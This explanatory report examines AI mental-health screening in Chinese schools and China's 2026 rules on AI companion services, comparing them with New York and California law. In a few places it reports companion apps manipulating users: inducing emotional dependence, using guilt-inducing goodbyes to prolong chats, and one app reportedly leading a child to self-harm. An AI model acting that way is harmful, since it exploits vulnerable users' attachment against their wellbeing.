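A fast test can still miss students at risk and flag many who are not. To illustrate with invented numbers, not Lingxin's data, suppose that 1% of 150,000 students, or 1,500, are at risk. Suppose also that the test flags 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). It would flag 1,350 of the at-risk students and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 148,500 students, or 7,425, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

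This happens because students who are not at risk far outnumber those who are, so even a small error rate among students not at risk produces many false alarms. The developers could require stronger evidence before the system sends an alert. The table compares the first test with a stricter one, using invented figures again: 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Result among 150,000 students | First test | Stricter test |
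|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 450 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 7,425 | 1,485 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 41% |

The stricter test falsely flags nearly 6,000 fewer students but misses another 300 who are in danger. If an alert only shows a student a helpline number, the first test is clearly better. If the alert goes straight to teachers and parents, more than 7,000 children may have to explain something they said in private, and some will get in trouble at home because of it.

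False alarms also take up counsellors' time. The first test produces 8,775 alerts. At half an hour each, following them up would take one counsellor more than two years of full-time work. If a school system can screen everyone in four days but needs months to talk to those it flags, a child in real danger could be left waiting behind several who are fine.

A sensible compromise is to use the sensitive test for offering help and require stronger evidence before telling anyone else. The chatbot could first ask the student directly about suicidal thoughts, which is good practice according to the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested. A trained counsellor could then speak to the student before anyone contacts the parents, unless the danger is immediate. This would reduce false alarms but add some delay, and it could still miss a student who denies everything.

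Students may also change what they say once they know about the alerts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving professional care, and their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. These were adults using chatbots by choice, so Chinese schoolchildren may feel differently. If they feel the same, alerts will discourage some of the students who need them most from speaking openly, and the test's sensitivity will be lower in use than it was in development.

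That is no reason to keep the alerts secret. Survey participants valued honesty in a chatbot more than warmth, and a school could hide the system only until a teacher first acted on something a student had told the chatbot.

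## What China's 2026 rules require

China's rules on dependence on companion chatbots and crisis handling took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them on 10 April as the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules in English.

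The CAC gave its reasons for the rules in a statement quoted in *告别“赛博恋人”？* (Cheng, 2026). It saw great potential for human-like AI in looking after children and keeping older people company, but also ethical problems and risks to children's health, information security and users' lives. Cases in China had added to the pressure. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) cites media reports from June 2025 that a companion app called Zhumengdao had led a ten-year-old girl to harm herself.

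### Which services fall under the rules

The Measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. This interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The Measures do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

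The CAC's December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuing" in its definition and had no list of exclusions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (Cui, 2026) that long-term memory and a set persona can create this kind of interaction, because users come to feel they are talking to a real person. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules just by calling its companion an assistant.

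### One user, from sign-up to crisis

When users join a companion app, the provider must ask for their age and an emergency contact, and must make clear that they are talking to an AI. The draft rules required emergency contacts at sign-up only from children and older people.

China's 2026 rules require AI companion apps to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. The draft would have required the apps to tell users to take a break. Neither version requires an app to cut off an adult user.

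Over the next month Wei talks until 3 a.m. most nights and stops seeing friends. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent message that the replies come from an AI. This is a weak remedy, because people can know they are talking to an AI and still be attached. Several users in *“擦边”，一夜终结*, a China Newsweek report (Qiu, 2026), said they had always known.

The stronger protection is a set of limits on the company itself. It may not please users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. This ban is ambiguous, since a regulator might have to show that Wei's friendships had suffered, or might only need to show that the app encouraged dependence. The company also may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. When Wei asks to leave, the app must stop promptly and may not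 prolong the conversation to keep Wei there. That should rule out at least some of the guilt-inducing goodbyes that the audit of major companion apps found.

Then Wei loses a job and writes in despair. When the provider detects extreme emotion, it must promptly generate calming replies that encourage Wei to seek help. Later that night, Wei states an intention to die. The provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly reach Wei's emergency contact.

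At this last point the draft also required a human to take over the conversation. The final text leaves the form of intervention to the provider, so a company could argue that a helpline number and an automatic message to Wei's sister are enough. Removing the requirement spares small companies the cost of a 24-hour crisis team and means fewer strangers read private conversations. But it lets a false alarm reach Wei's sister before any human has checked it.

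### Children and stored conversations

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or other virtual intimate relationship. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship for children if a guardian agreed. For other human-like services, the final rules require a guardian's consent only when the child is under 14.

Providers must also have a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. These protections only work if the provider knows which users are children. After the media exposed several apps, Zhumengdao began requiring every user over 18 to verify their real identity, which has made it harder for adults to confide anonymously.

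The Measures require providers to protect conversations with encryption or similar methods, and to let users copy and delete them. Providers may not share conversations with third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it.

The draft rules barred providers from training models on any conversation without the user's separate consent, but the final rules require that consent only for conversations that contain sensitive personal information. China's Personal Information Protection Law counts health information as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. An account of depression should therefore need separate consent, while a chat about dinner might not. The two are hard to separate in a companion app, where users may mention both within a minute. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, warns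 that companies that use data unless people opt out may have to change their practice.

### Safety assessments and fines

A provider must assess its service's safety when it launches the service, adds human-like features, or changes the service significantly with new technology. It must also do so once it has a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The assessment covers how the provider recognises and handles crises, how long people use the service, and how old they are. Outsiders lack much the same information about AiU, but the assessment report goes to the provincial internet regulator, and the Measures do not require anyone to publish it.

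If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order it to make changes. If it refuses or the breach is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and order it to stop the service. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangered someone's life or health and caused harm.

These fines are small for a large company. The maximum equals about two and a half hours of 2025 revenue at Zhipu, Lingxin's probable owner. An order to close the service would do far more damage. Breaches of data-protection law can also bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

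### How the rules might apply to Lingxin

No regulator is known to have ruled on Lingxin's products, so how the Measures apply to them has to be inferred. AiU is the clearest case, since Lingxin designed its characters with both features Sang identified, a persona and memory. If the app is still open to the public, the Measures almost certainly cover it, which would bar it from offering romantic characters to anyone under 18. The Measures do not define where friendship becomes an intimate relationship, so it is less clear whether AiU could offer a 16-year-old a devoted "older classmate".

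Lingxin and Zhipu have also supplied CharacterGLM to other companies. Dong and Wang point out that the final Measures dropped the draft's definition of a provider, and that neither version distinguished companies that serve users from those that supply the underlying model. Dong and Wang would hold a supplier responsible for harm in someone else's app mainly when the supplier knew, or should have known, about the dangerous use. The developer of a general-purpose model could often say it did not know, but CharacterGLM's developers would find that harder because they built the model to play characters, including romantic ones.

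The rules probably cover Emohaa too, or at least its open conversation, which gives emotional support and can continue for weeks. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), an official newspaper account, lists psychological healing among the uses of human-like AI. Emohaa's structured exercises are less clearly emotional interaction. The chatbot shows contact details to users at risk, which could satisfy the duty to encourage someone in despair to seek help, but not the duty to alert an emergency contact when the danger is clear. Emohaa may have changed since 2023. As a health-related service, it may also have to meet the health authorities' rules.

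It is much less clear whether the rules cover school cabins. A company could claim the exclusion for education services, but that exclusion doesn't apply if students have a continuing emotional relationship with the AI counsellor. The rules might not cover a cabin that gives each student one ten-minute screening, but they would probably cover one that remembers a student and invites them back every week.

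It is also unclear whether a school's own students are "the public". Latham & Watkins think services for internal use probably fall outside the Measures, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* read the draft the same way. A school could argue that a locked room for its own students is internal use. But Lingxin sells to hundreds of schools, and students are not employees testing a company tool. China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly exempt educational institutions that do not offer such services to the public. The 2026 Measures have no such clause, so either reading is possible.

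If the Measures apply, children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use the cabin, and the operator must let guardians receive safety alerts. The crisis article mentions guardians and emergency contacts but not teachers, so an operator that sends a student's words to the school may need consent or another legal basis. If the Measures do not apply, the cabin is still subject to general privacy and child-protection law, but not to the specific limits on emotional dependence.

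### Ethics review and the education ministry

Separate rules on ethics review could apply to a school cabin either way, because they cover AI development as well as services to the public. Latham & Watkins date these rules to 20 March 2026, while Duan and colleagues date them to 2 April. The dates probably differ because officials signed the rules before publishing them. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy.

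Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Duan and colleagues think human-like AI may well qualify. A developer can skip the second review if it has already been through a registration or approval process that includes ethics requirements. Small companies without an ethics committee can use an outside review centre.

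The Ministry of Education, meanwhile, is encouraging schools to use this kind of product. The eighth of ten mental-health measures it released on 24 October 2025 asks local authorities to explore AI psychological assistants and "smart stress-relief rooms", according to *MoE backs AI-powered 'psychological assistants'*. Separate guidelines allow pupils to use generative AI for "appropriate psychological adjustment" if teachers and parents supervise. iFlytek, one of Lingxin's competitors, already has its system in more than 4,900 schools.

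These policies are compatible in principle, since a supervised assistant need not foster dependence, but in practice they give schools conflicting incentives. A headteacher who installs a cabin can show that the school is following the ministry's advice, but it is hard to notice when a lonely student has begun to prefer the cabin to other people. The ministry could reduce this risk by telling schools which parts of the Measures it expects cabins to comply with.

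### Objections to the rules

Much of the criticism concerns thresholds. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Lin and Peng (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that there is no numerical standard for when an app is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires a human to step in. Companies may therefore interrupt people who are fine out of caution, or can excuse carelessness by claiming that they saw no clear sign.

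Liu Wei, a researcher on human-computer interaction, told Qiu that attachment develops over many conversations, so checking one message at a time will often miss it. Liu proposed looking for characters that demand an exclusive relationship or disparage real ones, for long and immersive use, and for replies that go along with negative thinking without any attempt to dissuade the user. Regulators could test an app for these signs, which makes them more useful than a general ban on pleasing users "excessively".

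Another objection, from Dong and Wang, is that the Measures base special protection on age alone. Children and older people get their own articles, but a 30-year-old with severe depression gets the same protection as any other adult until a crisis. This is a serious gap for a mental-health product like Emohaa. Under China's Civil Code, whether people can act for themselves already depends on mental condition as well as age.

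They propose assessing users before they access high-risk features, such as a customised partner, and reassessing them if their behaviour changes. The provider could then limit the time or features available to people at higher risk. They acknowledge that this would involve very private information and could label people unfairly, so they would ban using that information for advertising or pricing and let users appeal to a human reviewer.

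One part of the proposal would probably do harm. Dong and Wang say a user's contact person should not control access to the service, but their suggested wording requires that person's consent before a provider offers companionship to someone with a mental-health problem. An adult who has hidden their depression from their family would have to reveal it or lie on the questionnaire. Many would lie, and the provider would know less about them than before.

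Even without such an assessment, the Measures require companies to watch for distress while protecting privacy. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, says in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that providers will inevitably have to pay attention to users' condition, and that how to balance this with users' autonomy remains unsettled.

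### Comparison with New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares both laws with China's draft rules, but the table uses the final Chinese text.

| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | All users; a reminder about time every two hours | All users, at the start and every three hours | Anyone who might reasonably be misled; known minors, every three hours |
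| Suicidal users | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact if the danger is clear | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service |
| Inducing dependence | Banned | No rule | No rule |
| Enforcement | Regulators, with fines up to 200,000 yuan | Attorney general, with penalties up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

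California's bill originally included a provision to stop chatbots from giving children rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. Legislators removed it after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the evidence of addiction was too weak to justify government action. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which industry groups had opposed.

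Xin concludes that the American laws treat users as rational people who can choose their own relationships and need help only in extreme cases, while China's rules treat them as vulnerable and try to protect their ties to others. This fairly describes what the rules cover, but China's are not stricter in every way. A company fined New York's maximum daily penalty would owe roughly as much after two days as China's largest fine under the Measures. A New Yorker in crisis also gets a referral without the company telling their family, which some people would much prefer.

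### What has happened since the rules appeared

The most visible effect so far has been large companies withdrawing user-made AI characters. The companies behind Doubao and Qianwen, two of China's biggest AI assistants, announced in early July that they would remove theirs on the 15th, and Tencent had already closed a similar feature in Yuanbao. Zhang told Lin and Peng that these platforms hosted too many characters to check each one, so closing the whole feature was safer.

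Adults lost companions that the rules would have let them keep. One woman told Qiu she had used recordings of her boyfriend, who died in a car crash in June, to recreate his voice. The closure notice came four days after she finished, and she felt she had lost him again. The Measures require a company to warn users before it ends a service, but they set no minimum notice period and do not require the company to help users move a character to another service.

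Regulators have mainly pursued sexual content and weak protection of children, which are easier to prove than emotional dependence. Reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily found in April and May that children could skip the youth mode on several apps with one tap. Officials in Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, taken down, and another, MoMood, suspended its service, both before the Measures took effect. A commentator quoted by Lin and Peng said that a campaign in Shanghai had removed 14,000 AI characters. On 20 July the CAC publicised a national campaign whose targets included characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content.

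No known enforcement action under the Measures has involved a fine or named Lingxin, but the known reports date from July 2026 or earlier, so there may be later cases. It is also unclear what Huang, Lingxin or Zhipu think of the rules.
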